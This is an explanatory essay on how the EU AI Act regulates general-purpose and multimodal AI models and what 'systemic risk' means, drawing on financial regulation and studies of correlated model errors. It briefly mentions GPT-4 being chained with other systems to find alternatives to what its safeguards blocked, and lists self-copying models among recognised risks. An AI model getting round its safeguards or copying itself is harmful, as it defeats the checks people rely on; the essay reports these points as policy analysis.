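# Regulating the systemic risks of general-purpose, multimodal AI whose functions keep expanding

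## General-purpose and multimodal models, and the law that covers them

A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, from translating a letter to writing software, and developers can build it into many different products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Many such models are also multimodal, meaning they handle images, sound or video as well as text. Their developers often add functions after release. Because large numbers of people and organisations rely on the same few models, a fault or misuse could do harm well beyond a single customer. Lawmakers have begun to treat this as a systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm to a whole system or society. The European Union has the most detailed rules on the subject in its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

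### Models, systems and modalities

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that together turn an input into an output. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers using example data to improve the outputs. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe how every new task used to require a new model and a newly labelled set of data. Even then, the model could perform poorly on data from a different source. One that detected brain tumours well in one medical centre's scans did markedly worse on similar scans from another centre. Since about 2020, developers have instead trained single models on enormous amounts of data and adapted each one to many tasks.

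A doctor or a student cannot use a model on its own. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, quote a passage of the AI Act that describes models as essential components of AI systems and adds that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. In practice, these also include standing instructions, content filters, and tools such as web search. The same model can therefore be part of thousands of systems that behave quite differently, and the Act sets separate duties for models and systems.

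A modality is a kind of input or output: text, images, audio, video, or actions on a computer such as clicking and typing. A model's input and output can be in different modalities. For example, a model that describes an X-ray in writing takes in an image and produces text. For legal purposes, the Commission counts computer code as text and speech as audio.

### From trained model to hospital tool

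The American company OpenAI trains the models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. OpenAI is therefore the provider of both the model and the ChatGPT system, and both sets of duties apply. Offering only a finished chatbot would not exempt the company from the rules for models, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as placed on the market once a chatbot containing it becomes available in the EU through a website.

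A hospital that buys ChatGPT accounts for its staff is a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so a patient who asks the same chatbot about a rash at home is not a deployer.

Suppose next that the hospital's own programmers connect to OpenAI's model over the internet and build a tool that drafts discharge letters from doctors' notes. They are downstream developers because they build on a model that somebody else trained. Under the Act, the hospital is a "downstream provider", since it has made an AI system around a model and put that system into service under its own name. It is also a deployer, because its staff use the tool. It does not become the provider of the model unless it retrains the model on a very large scale. If the hospital instead buys the tool from a medical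 device company, that company is the downstream provider and the hospital is only a deployer.

A developer outside the EU is still the provider of its model if a customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market. A customer who sells the product there anyway becomes the model's provider.

Knowledge and control are spread unevenly along this chain. The hospital decides who uses the tool and whether a doctor reads each letter before it goes out, but it did not choose the training data and usually cannot inspect it. The model's developer knows the training data but does not control how the hospital uses the tool. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that legal duties should follow control and foreseeability, among other things, so that those who train a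 model answer for its design and documentation and those who deploy it answer for supervising its use. The current Act roughly fits that scheme, though its first draft did not.

### A law that sorted products by purpose

The European Commission published that draft, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, on 21 April 2021. It followed the logic of European product safety law. According to the EU briefing *Artificial intelligence act*, it focused on "the specific utilisation of AI systems and associated risks". The draft would ban a few uses, place heavy duties on a longer list of high-risk uses, and place light duties or none on most other uses. The final Act keeps these tiers. The high-risk uses listed on the Commission's *AI Act* web page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in robot-assisted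 surgery.

Placing a product in one of the Act's risk categories requires knowing its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This is easy for a CV-sorting program, but Gstrein and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model is hard to assign to any category because it has no single intended use. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared the attempt to fitting a square peg into a round hole. If the law accepted a developer's claim that its model had no particular purpose, the model would escape the high-risk rules even while customers used it to reject job applicants. If the law counted every possible use, nearly every general-purpose model would be high-risk, and its developer would have to guard against uses it had never heard of.

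The problem became urgent while the draft was still being negotiated. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the Act with new definitions for general-purpose AI systems and for "foundation models", a common name for large models that others adapt. According to Gstrein and colleagues, the Parliament wanted to catch faults such as language bias early in development, whatever the final application. How to regulate general-purpose AI was among the most disputed points in that autumn's talks between the Parliament, the member states and the Commission. They settled it on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session.

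The compromise kept the risk tiers for systems and added a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which applies regardless of how a model is eventually used. Every provider of such a model must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. It must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. Providers of freely licensed open-source models are exempt from these last two duties under certain conditions. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations are among the most advanced. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and they cannot use the open-source exemption.

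Intended purpose still determines how the Act treats a system, however. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 counts a multi-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. On that reading, a system's classification depends a good deal on how the company words its instructions and advertising.

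### The legal definition and the 10^23 test

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. The model must display "significant generality", be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and be of a kind that developers can integrate into a variety of downstream systems or applications. It does not matter how the provider distributes the model. The definition mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data as a typical case, not a requirement. In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data without human labels. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It does not mention modalities, so a text-only model can qualify.

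This leaves a company with little to measure. How many tasks make a wide range, and how well must the model do them? In its July 2025 guidelines the Commission conceded that it could not draw up a precise list of tasks or capabilities, and offered a stand-in that is simpler to check. A model is presumptively general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

- Its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), that is, more than a 1 followed by 23 zeros of elementary calculations.
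- It can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The threshold of 10^23 FLOP comes from a remark in the Act's preamble that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, should count as general. Training compute reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one), so training a billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission had first proposed a threshold of 10^22, as the law firm Freshfields notes. It raised the threshold because the smaller models among its reference examples came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research. Even the higher threshold is not very selective. When the guidelines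 came out, the news site The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met it and another 126 that might.

The second condition concerns only a model's outputs. The Commission reasons that a model that generates language can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other modality brings such a wide range of abilities. It also includes image and video generators, which are usually narrower but still flexible enough. A weather model or a chess program does not meet the condition, however much compute was used to train it.

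The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech. It meets both conditions, because it produces text and its training compute is ten times the threshold. The Commission nevertheless concludes that it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it can do competently. Conversely, a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it has the necessary breadth. The two conditions are therefore a first screen, and the classification ultimately depends on the wording of Article 3(63).

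An earlier EU draft might well have covered the transcription model. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, quotes that draft's definition, which covered systems able to perform "generally applicable functions" and gave speech recognition as an example. Under that wording, one function could be enough if it was useful in many places. The final Act requires a single model to be able to perform many distinct tasks, which better fits the concern about models that do a bit of everything. It also means that added functions can change a model's classification. If the developer taught the transcription model to translate, summarise and answer questions about recordings, the case for excluding it would weaken, and the guidelines do not specify when it would fail.

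The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and says it may change the method. Its guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation of the Act.

### When the rules began to apply

The Act's parts took effect in stages, and the rules on models came well before those on high-risk systems. That gap widened in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Technical standards were late and so were the national authorities, and lawmakers therefore postponed the high-risk rules. They left the dates for general-purpose models alone. For the hospital this has an odd result. The Commission can already fine the provider of the underlying model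 for missing documentation, but if the hospital's tool is high-risk because it belongs to a medical device, the Act's requirements for the tool itself start only in August 2028. The main dates, which combine the amendment with the timetable in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, are these:

- 2 August 2025: the duties of providers of general-purpose models begin, for models that reach the market from then on.
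- 27 July 2026: the amendment enters into force.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains the power to enforce those duties, including with fines.
- 2 August 2027: models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk rules begin for listed uses such as recruitment and education, instead of in August 2026.
- 2 August 2028: the high-risk rules begin for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

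## What makes a risk systemic

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Lawmakers took the term from financial regulation, where economists and lawyers have argued over its meaning since the 1980s. The Act applies it to rather different dangers, which explains much of the dispute over which harms and models the term should cover.

### Systemic risk in finance

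*What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) defines systemic risk as the risk of breakdowns "in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". In a systemic breakdown, most of the parts get into trouble together. One bank's failure costs its owners and creditors money, but when hundreds fail at once, payments and lending may stop even for people who never dealt with any of them.

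Kaufman and Scott found that writers on banking used the term for three different things:

- A big shock, such as a collapse in asset prices, hits most of the economy at nearly the same time. Definitions of this kind usually leave open how the harm travels.
- In a chain reaction, Bank A defaults on a payment to Bank B. The loss exceeds B's capital, so B defaults on Bank C, and so on. Only Bank A need have suffered the original shock.
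- In a common shock, the banks may owe each other nothing but hold similar assets. When one fails, depositors and investors look for others like it and withdraw their money before they know which ones are sound.

Kaufman and Scott found little evidence of chain reactions in American banking, although these are the best-known picture of systemic risk. When Continental Illinois failed in 1984, it was the seventh-largest bank in the United States, and nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The government's deposit insurer protected all creditors, so no bank lost anything. Congressional staff later calculated that, without that protection, 27 other banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost 60 cents of every dollar, more than ten times the actual loss rate. None would have become insolvent if creditors had lost ten cents. Kaufman and Scott concluded that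 banks mostly fail together because the same slump in farming, property or oil hits all of them. However, *Systemic Risk* (Schwarcz, 2008) cites research attributing between a third and a half of the bank failures of the Great Depression to contagion and chains of cash shortages.

The common shock is probably the more useful picture for AI. Hospitals that use the same model share its faults even though they don't owe each other money, much as banks with similar loans share a slump. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, in a policy note based on a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, include common exposures among five sources of systemic financial risk. They compare the danger to a lack of diversity in a biological system, which one change in climate can then destroy. Another source is a lack of substitutes, where very few suppliers provide a critical service. They expect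 AI to worsen both problems if many institutions rely on a handful of models and find it expensive to switch. The other three sources are heavy borrowing, complex links between institutions, and the mismatch between deposits that customers can withdraw at once and loans that banks cannot quickly sell.

Schwarcz wanted a definition of systemic risk that regulators could use. He defines it as the risk that a shock triggers a chain of failures or of significant losses among financial institutions or markets, making capital scarcer or more expensive. He also explains why the market will not solve the problem by itself. A firm that takes a risk keeps the profit, while others bear much of the damage if the system fails, so no firm has enough reason to limit the risks it takes. He compares this to a shared pasture that every farmer overgrazes.

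The 2010 EU regulation that created the European Systemic Risk Board defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The current version, as summarised by the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, also includes harm to the economy of a single member state and recognises that all types of financial intermediaries, markets and infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree. The definition thus identifies both the system at risk and who outside it would be harmed, but sets no minimum size for the firm where the disruption starts.

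Even so, the term has never been very exact. *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, a chapter written six years after Kaufman and Scott's article, examined whether regulators could use the term to identify dangerous firms in advance and found it still "vague and amorphous".

### Large, widespread and catastrophic harms

A large loss need not be systemic. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to default after Russia stopped paying its debts. The fund had so many contracts with other institutions that the US Federal Reserve feared a rush of forced sales, which might have closed some markets for days, so it brokered a settlement. Another hedge fund, Amaranth, failed some years later, but its losses fell in a small and isolated market, and analysts whom Schwarcz cites saw little systemic risk.

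A widespread harm is not necessarily systemic. An ordinary fall in share prices hurts nearly every investor, yet the markets keep working. Schwarcz calls this "systematic" risk and warns regulators against suppressing it, because such swings help to keep markets in balance. He also warns against using "systemic" as a political label for any large failure after it happens. Similarly, if a chatbot gives a million people the wrong birthday for a film star, the error is widespread, but no institution stops working because of it. Kaufman and Scott's "big shock" concept distinguishes widespread from systemic harm less sharply, since it can include a severe downturn that affects everyone.

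Catastrophic risk differs from systemic risk in the financial sense. Limn's *Systems at Risk as Risk to the System* separates that sense from a broader one, which covers large-scale disasters with extreme uncertainty and possibly irreversible harm. Someone who released an engineered virus could kill many people without a failure spreading between institutions. The disaster might then overwhelm hospitals and supply chains, but its severity would not depend on that.

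The AI Act mixes different notions of systemic risk. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, points out that systemic risk in finance comes from links within the financial system, whereas many risks from AI models arise from how the models interact with society. On this broader view, almost any serious social harm could count as systemic, including damage to elections and deeper inequality.

### Two EU laws compared

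The Act's definition is in Article 3(65). The EU had already used the term in its Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services that imposes extra duties on very large platforms and search engines. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, compare the two laws in detail. The main differences are these:

| Point | AI Act, Article 3(65) | DSA, Article 34(1) |
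|---|---|---|
| Form | A definition | An open list of risks, with no definition |
| Source of the risk | "High-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models | The design or functioning of a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Economic effect | A significant impact on the EU market | None required |
| Health and safety | Public health, safety and public security | Public health, public security, minors, gender-based violence, and physical and mental well-being |
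| Rights | Fundamental rights | Fundamental rights, including non-discrimination |
| Society | "Society as a whole" | Civic discourse and elections |
| Illegal content | Not in the definition | A separate item on the list |
| Spread | At scale "across the value chain" | Rapid and wide spread among users |

The two laws describe different ways that risks spread. A value chain runs from the model, through the products that companies build on it, to the people who use them, so a fault in the model can reach the customers of thousands of businesses. On a platform, posts and images pass from user to user, often helped by the software that decides what people see.

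The market clause is harder to explain. The wording seems to require a significant impact on the EU market, whether that impact comes from a model's reach or from its harmful effects. If this covers only trade and prices, the risk from a model that damaged elections but cost businesses nothing might fall outside the definition. The AI Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, does not seem enough to explain the clause, since the DSA has the same basis but no such clause. Hacker and colleagues propose reading the EU market as a legal order that includes fundamental rights, so that a serious violation of those rights is itself an impact on the market. They admit that the wording is inconclusive and would prefer lawmakers to delete the clause.

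The EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also lists cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the recital, systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach. They also depend on how autonomous the model is, which tools it can use, how easily people can remove its safeguards, and whether it has "novel or combined modalities". New functions and new kinds of input or output can therefore change the risk of a model that is already in use.

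Only the recital's last item closely resembles the financial idea of systemic risk. It describes an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Most of the other items are kinds of harm or misuse, and the recital gives no criterion for when one of them is serious or connected enough to count as systemic.

### Risks "specific to" the most advanced models

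Article 3(65) also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and this limit excludes more risks than any other. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues consider three ways to read "specific to".

On one reading, a risk is systemic only if it belongs to a category that only the most advanced models pose. Very few risks would qualify. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, looked at the risks that OpenAI reported in 2023 for GPT-4, then its most advanced model. Developers had already seen most of these risks, including false statements, bias, disinformation and help with weapons, in smaller predecessors. The new risk was that GPT-4 could be chained together with other systems to find dangerous alternatives to things its own safeguards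 blocked.

Another reading is based on the level of risk. If a newer model gives a would-be bomb-maker or hacker far more help than an older one does, the additional danger is specific to the newer model. This reading fits the Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the recital's remark that systemic risks increase with capabilities.

The broadest reading requires only that the most advanced models have the capability, even if many others have it too. Producing text would then be enough, and false or discriminatory text from almost any chatbot could be a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues, who think the level of risk is what matters, would prefer this reading, but they conclude that the law does not support it. The Act measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and computing power, and the Commission's guidelines treat them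 as more than the ordinary ability to generate content.

A danger that is very high but roughly equal in old and new models is therefore not systemic under the Act. Hacker and colleagues give the example of image generators that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Many of these are far less capable than the most advanced models but still cause serious harm. A model can also lose its systemic status because a competitor releases a better one, even though its users and its faults stay the same. The DSA largely avoids this problem, since a platform's status depends on how many people use it, not on how its technology compares with the newest.

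### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues offer their own account, which they drew from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. They assess a risk by four criteria:

- Scale: the harm affects a large part of a system or population.
- Collective harm: the damage exceeds the sum of the individual injuries, as when people stop trusting the courts.
- Irreversibility: some of the damage may be impossible to undo.
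- Complexity: connections between the parts let failures spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a systemic risk can arise. The first is a single model that many organisations depend on, so a bias in it can affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. The second is several models that fail together because developers trained them on similar data or gave them similar designs. Trading programs might all sell at once, for example. The third is the combination of a model and a platform. Their main example is Grok, a chatbot that produced intimate images of people without their consent on the social network X. The fourth is the combination of a model and an institution, such as a police force whose software learns from biased records and keeps sending patrols to the same neighbourhoods.

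This account restores the connections that mattered in finance and that the AI Act mostly leaves out. It helps less with borderline cases, because Hacker and colleagues set no minimum for any criterion and do not say whether a risk must meet all four. A regulator using the framework would still have to decide how much collective harm makes a risk systemic.

### Three test cases

Hacker and colleagues apply the DSA, the AI Act and their own framework to three kinds of harm. Discrimination at scale fits the DSA most easily, because the DSA's list expressly includes the right to non-discrimination. Under the AI Act, the question is whether advanced models make discrimination worse, and the evidence is mixed. Some studies found that larger models show less open bias after training with human feedback. Another found that hidden bias, which appears in a model's associations, grew with size in Meta's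 Llama and OpenAI's GPT families. Hacker and colleagues still conclude that discrimination qualifies, because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. On the market clause, they argue that biased hiring and lending keep workers out of suitable jobs and deny credit to people who could repay it.

Their conclusion is reasonable policy, but its legal basis is less secure, because the Act asks for a risk specific to a model's capabilities, and wide use and trust are facts about its reach. Their own framework avoids this difficulty by treating discrimination as systemic once it affects a substantial part of a protected group and the disadvantages in work, housing and credit reinforce each other. Correcting the model later would not make up for the years in which employers turned people down.

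False statements, often called hallucinations, are even harder to treat as a systemic risk under the AI Act, because better models make fewer of them. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison that found rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for its successor, GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the legal argument rests on the direction of the change. If the most advanced models are the most accurate, false statements are hardly specific to them. One might reply that an advanced model's errors, though rarer, are more convincing because they come with better prose and plausible sources, so people act on them more often. Hacker and colleagues call this argument "a narrow road" to recognition under the Act.

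The DSA covers false statements by AI about elections or individuals, but only if a very large platform or search engine has built the AI into its service. For Hacker and colleagues, whether false statements pose a systemic risk depends on how widespread they are. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. This gravely harmed him, but Hacker and colleagues would not call such an error systemic unless it stopped being exceptional and false statements became so common that people lost trust in news, public debate and evidence in court.

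Environmental damage is the least obvious case. The DSA does not list it, although lawyers have argued that climate damage harms public health and fundamental rights, which the DSA does list. To argue that it is a systemic risk under the AI Act, Hacker and colleagues cite the most advanced models' disproportionate use of energy and water, especially by "reasoning" models that compute for longer before they answer. They also cite work by the European Central Bank and the European Environment Agency on the economic effects of climate change. Environmental damage clearly qualifies as systemic under their framework, because carbon stays in the atmosphere for centuries and a hotter climate increases the need to cool data centres.

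It is also doubtful whether a model's energy use is a systemic risk. Energy use depends on how developers train and run a model, and a less capable model could use just as much if its design were inefficient. It is unclear how emissions would propagate "across the value chain", as Article 3(65) requires. If every large use of energy counted as a systemic risk, the term would be much less useful for distinguishing AI models from steelworks or airlines.

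### A small model in every hospital

Two hypothetical cases show most clearly how the definitions differ. In the first, every hospital in the EU writes its discharge letters with the same small general-purpose model. Its developer trained it with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold above which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. After an update, the model starts to leave out warnings about dangerous combinations of medicines. Doctors have come to trust the model and sign the letters, and no hospital has another tool ready. In the second case, a company trains a very large model with 10^26 FLOP and gives only 300 engineers access to it.

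In Kaufman and Scott's terms, the hospital model is a clear source of common shock. Cecchetti and colleagues would add that the hospitals lack a substitute. Schwarcz's definition and the 2010 regulation concern only finance, so they cover neither model, but the reasoning behind them suggests that the hospital model poses a systemic risk. The framework of Hacker and colleagues suggests the same, at the levels of the single model and of the model within an institution. The DSA applies to neither model because neither is part of a very large platform or search engine.

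Under the AI Act, the answer is roughly the opposite. The hospital model is not among the most advanced, and its error is not specific to advanced capabilities, so the risk is not systemic under Article 3(65) however many patients it affects. The Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold as having systemic risk, and the number of users is one of its criteria, but Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must still pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The hospital's tool might be a high-risk system under other parts of the Act, but those rules depend on the tool's purpose, not on how many hospitals share the model behind it. The very large model is presumed to fall under the systemic-risk rules, though its provider can try to show that it poses no such risk.

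Carey argues that a model below the threshold could be dangerous inside critical infrastructure, while one trained with more computing power might pose no systemic risk.

The Act's choice can still be defended. If the very large model could help an amateur produce a nerve agent, just one of its 300 users might cause a disaster. Someone could also steal the model, or the company could open it to millions of people within a day. A regulator can test capabilities before release but can count users only afterwards. The framework of Hacker and colleagues is weaker here because each of its levels describes models that are already in wide use, fail alongside others, or are embedded in a platform or an institution.

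Kutterer describes an approach that could cover both models. In 2023 the Commission published a study of disinformation about the war in Ukraine, in which independent researchers measured risk by combining the severity of content with the size of its audience. The more dangerous the content, the smaller the audience it needed to become a systemic risk. By analogy, the hospital model could count as a systemic risk because of its reach, and the very large model because of the severity of the harm it makes possible. Kutterer cautions that the method does not transfer directly, since a model's output does not automatically reach the public the way a post on a platform does.

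### Does the term name a danger at all?

Carey mainly objects that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for not knowing what these models will do. The computing threshold, for example, determines whether extra duties apply to a company, but doesn't specify which harm it is supposed to prevent. High-impact capabilities are no clearer, because the Act defines them by comparison with whatever the best models can do at the time. Kutterer had already noticed that the definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk in the provisional text of December 2023 relied on each other. Carey borrows a phrase from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and calls such rules "empty" formulas, which give the impression of a decision while postponing it.

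Carey expects the developers of the models to largely fill this gap, because they have the technical knowledge, took part in drafting the Code of Practice, and carry out the risk assessments. Carey fears that they will favour risks they can measure and neglect threats to fundamental rights. The final Code of July 2025 partly fills the gap by naming four risks that every signatory must assess. But it also supports Carey's concern about rights, because discrimination is not one of the four, although providers must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks.

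Vague terms also give officials considerable power. Hacker and colleagues report Andrea Palumbo's concern that the AI Act and the DSA delegate political choices without making clear how much discretion they grant, or to whom. How much false content a democracy should tolerate, for instance, is a political question. Palumbo contrasts this with financial regulation, where supervisors have more explicit mandates and sets of indicators. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because the meaning of "systemic risk" remained unclear in finance too.

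The usual reply is that a precise definition would soon be out of date. A closed list of dangers from 2021, before ChatGPT, would have missed many. The Act therefore lets the Commission adjust the threshold and the criteria. Kutterer argues that codes of practice can keep up with safety research better than formal standards, which take longer to agree. Carey accepts that models need regulation and that the law must adapt, but argues that each adjustment will follow what earlier models have done. Meanwhile, companies cannot tell what the law will require of their next model.

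The science behind a seemingly precise law can also change. Carey recalls EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which aimed to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Experts later questioned whether it was wise to catch mainly large fish, because removing them weakened the genetic stock. The case shows why lawmakers want room to revise a rule, but also that a rule with a stated aim is easier to correct, because people can check whether it works.

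Hacker and colleagues suggest that the Act could keep some flexibility without stretching the definition of systemic risk. It could define the risk by the harm and how it spreads, whatever the model's rank, and state separately which providers carry the extra duties. Lawmakers might still set a computing threshold, a minimum company size or a release date for those duties, to spare small firms or focus on the most likely sources of harm. The hospital model could then pose a systemic risk while its developer remained exempt, and lawmakers would have to defend that exemption as a policy choice.

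## Why breadth, shared use and added modalities could spread harm across society

People made the case that general-purpose models could harm society as a whole before there was much evidence for it. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Governing General Purpose AI*, a German think tank's policy brief from the time when the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, warned that the shortcomings of one model could spread to thousands of systems built on it. The argument has four premises:

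- Many sectors rely on a few models, so their errors coincide.
- The models reach so many people that small effects add up to large totals.
- Added modalities open new routes to harm and bring new kinds of error.
- One model combines abilities that used to sit in separate tools, so its harms cross the borders between regulators.

Researchers have measured parts of the first three premises. Different models often make the same mistakes, a single conversation with a chatbot can change people's political views, and the best models still misread simple pictures. Nobody has measured whether these effects would together cause a hospital system or an election to break down. The premise about regulators is almost entirely an inference.

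### Ten hospitals and a 2 percent failure rate

Suppose that ten hospitals use AI tools to write discharge letters, and that each tool malfunctions on 2 percent of days. In one region every hospital has its own tool, and the failures are independent. In another region all ten hospitals share a single tool. Over a year, the two regions compare as follows:

| | Ten independent tools | One shared tool |
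|---|---|---|
| Failures, counted in hospital-days | 73 | 73 |
| Days with at least one hospital affected | about 67 | about 7 |
| Days with three or more affected | one every three years or so | about 7 |
| Days with all ten affected | practically never | about 7 |

The average hospital does equally well in both regions. The region with the shared tool has far fewer bad days, but each one affects every hospital. The total harm is the same in both regions if each faulty letter hurts one patient and has no further effect. But hospitals in difficulty normally borrow staff from their neighbours or send patients to them. When all ten fail together, none can help the others, and the damage can be much greater than that of ten separate failures.

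Researchers call the widespread use of one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with fields planted with a single crop. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) traces the formal argument to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that society can be worse off when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative available to them. For example, each hospital has good reason to buy the most accurate tool, but no hospital bears all the harm that results when they all make the same errors.

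Most real cases lie between full independence and a single shared tool. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for this middle ground. If N agents have errors of variance σ², and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of their average error is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. For the hospitals, σ² is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.0196. If the correlation between their tools' errors were one half, the variance would be 0.0108 with ten different tools and would stay above 0.0098 however many the region bought. The benefit of using different tools therefore depends on how strongly the errors of real models correlate.

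### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they agreed 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42 percent, against about 13 percent by chance.

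Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Buying from several leading suppliers may therefore spread risk less than buyers might hope, because the most accurate models also tend to make the most similar mistakes.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Two excellent models could rarely fail together and still give the same answer nearly every time they do. Some of the agreement may also come from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. In at least some of these cases, the models agreed because the question was flawed.

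In a newer study with similar findings, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They then compared the part of each model's trading that was not a response to the price gap. Across the 21 possible pairs, more capable models behaved more alike. Unlike in the study by Kim and colleagues, having the same provider made no significant difference, although 21 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Averaging across models could not reduce the variance in behaviour below about half that of a single model, which implies a correlation of nearly one half between models. This figure comes from trading and may not apply to medicine.

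Correlated errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another's work. When Kim and colleagues used a model as the judge, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A hospital that uses a second chatbot to check its discharge letters may therefore gain less protection than it would if the two chatbots made independent errors.

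It is harder to show that whole sectors depend on the same few models. Cecchetti and colleagues report that European banks use AI mostly for customer support, detecting fraud and money laundering, and sorting clients or transactions into groups. In Colombia, about one in three of the 3,152 court employees in an official survey had used AI, most often ChatGPT. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) cites that survey and reports a test of 15 models on 1,042 questions checked by legal experts. The best model answered 90.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but on questions requiring written answers no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were the right ones. The models had no internet access during the test, so tools that look up the law may do better.

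These figures show that many people in important institutions use the same products, but not how many courts or banks would be unable to work if one model failed, which matters more for systemic risk.

### Whether competing models add variety

Hospitals and banks can choose among many competing models, but those models may still share the same gaps. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared product recommendations by models from the competitors OpenAI and Anthropic. The models often recommended different brands, which is some evidence that competition keeps models different. But they tended to leave out the same little-known brands, probably because both companies draw on much the same web pages, so a small manufacturer missing from one chatbot's recommendations can't count on appearing in the other's.

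Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object differently, accepting that errors may coincide but doubting that this does as much harm as critics suppose. Their main example is hiring, where critics fear that if every employer uses the same algorithm, a person rejected once will never find work. They reply that the number of jobs stays the same. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without, whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. The runner-up at one firm may be the first choice of the next, since the first firm's favourite is no longer available. A single algorithm might also make discrimination easier to find and correct.

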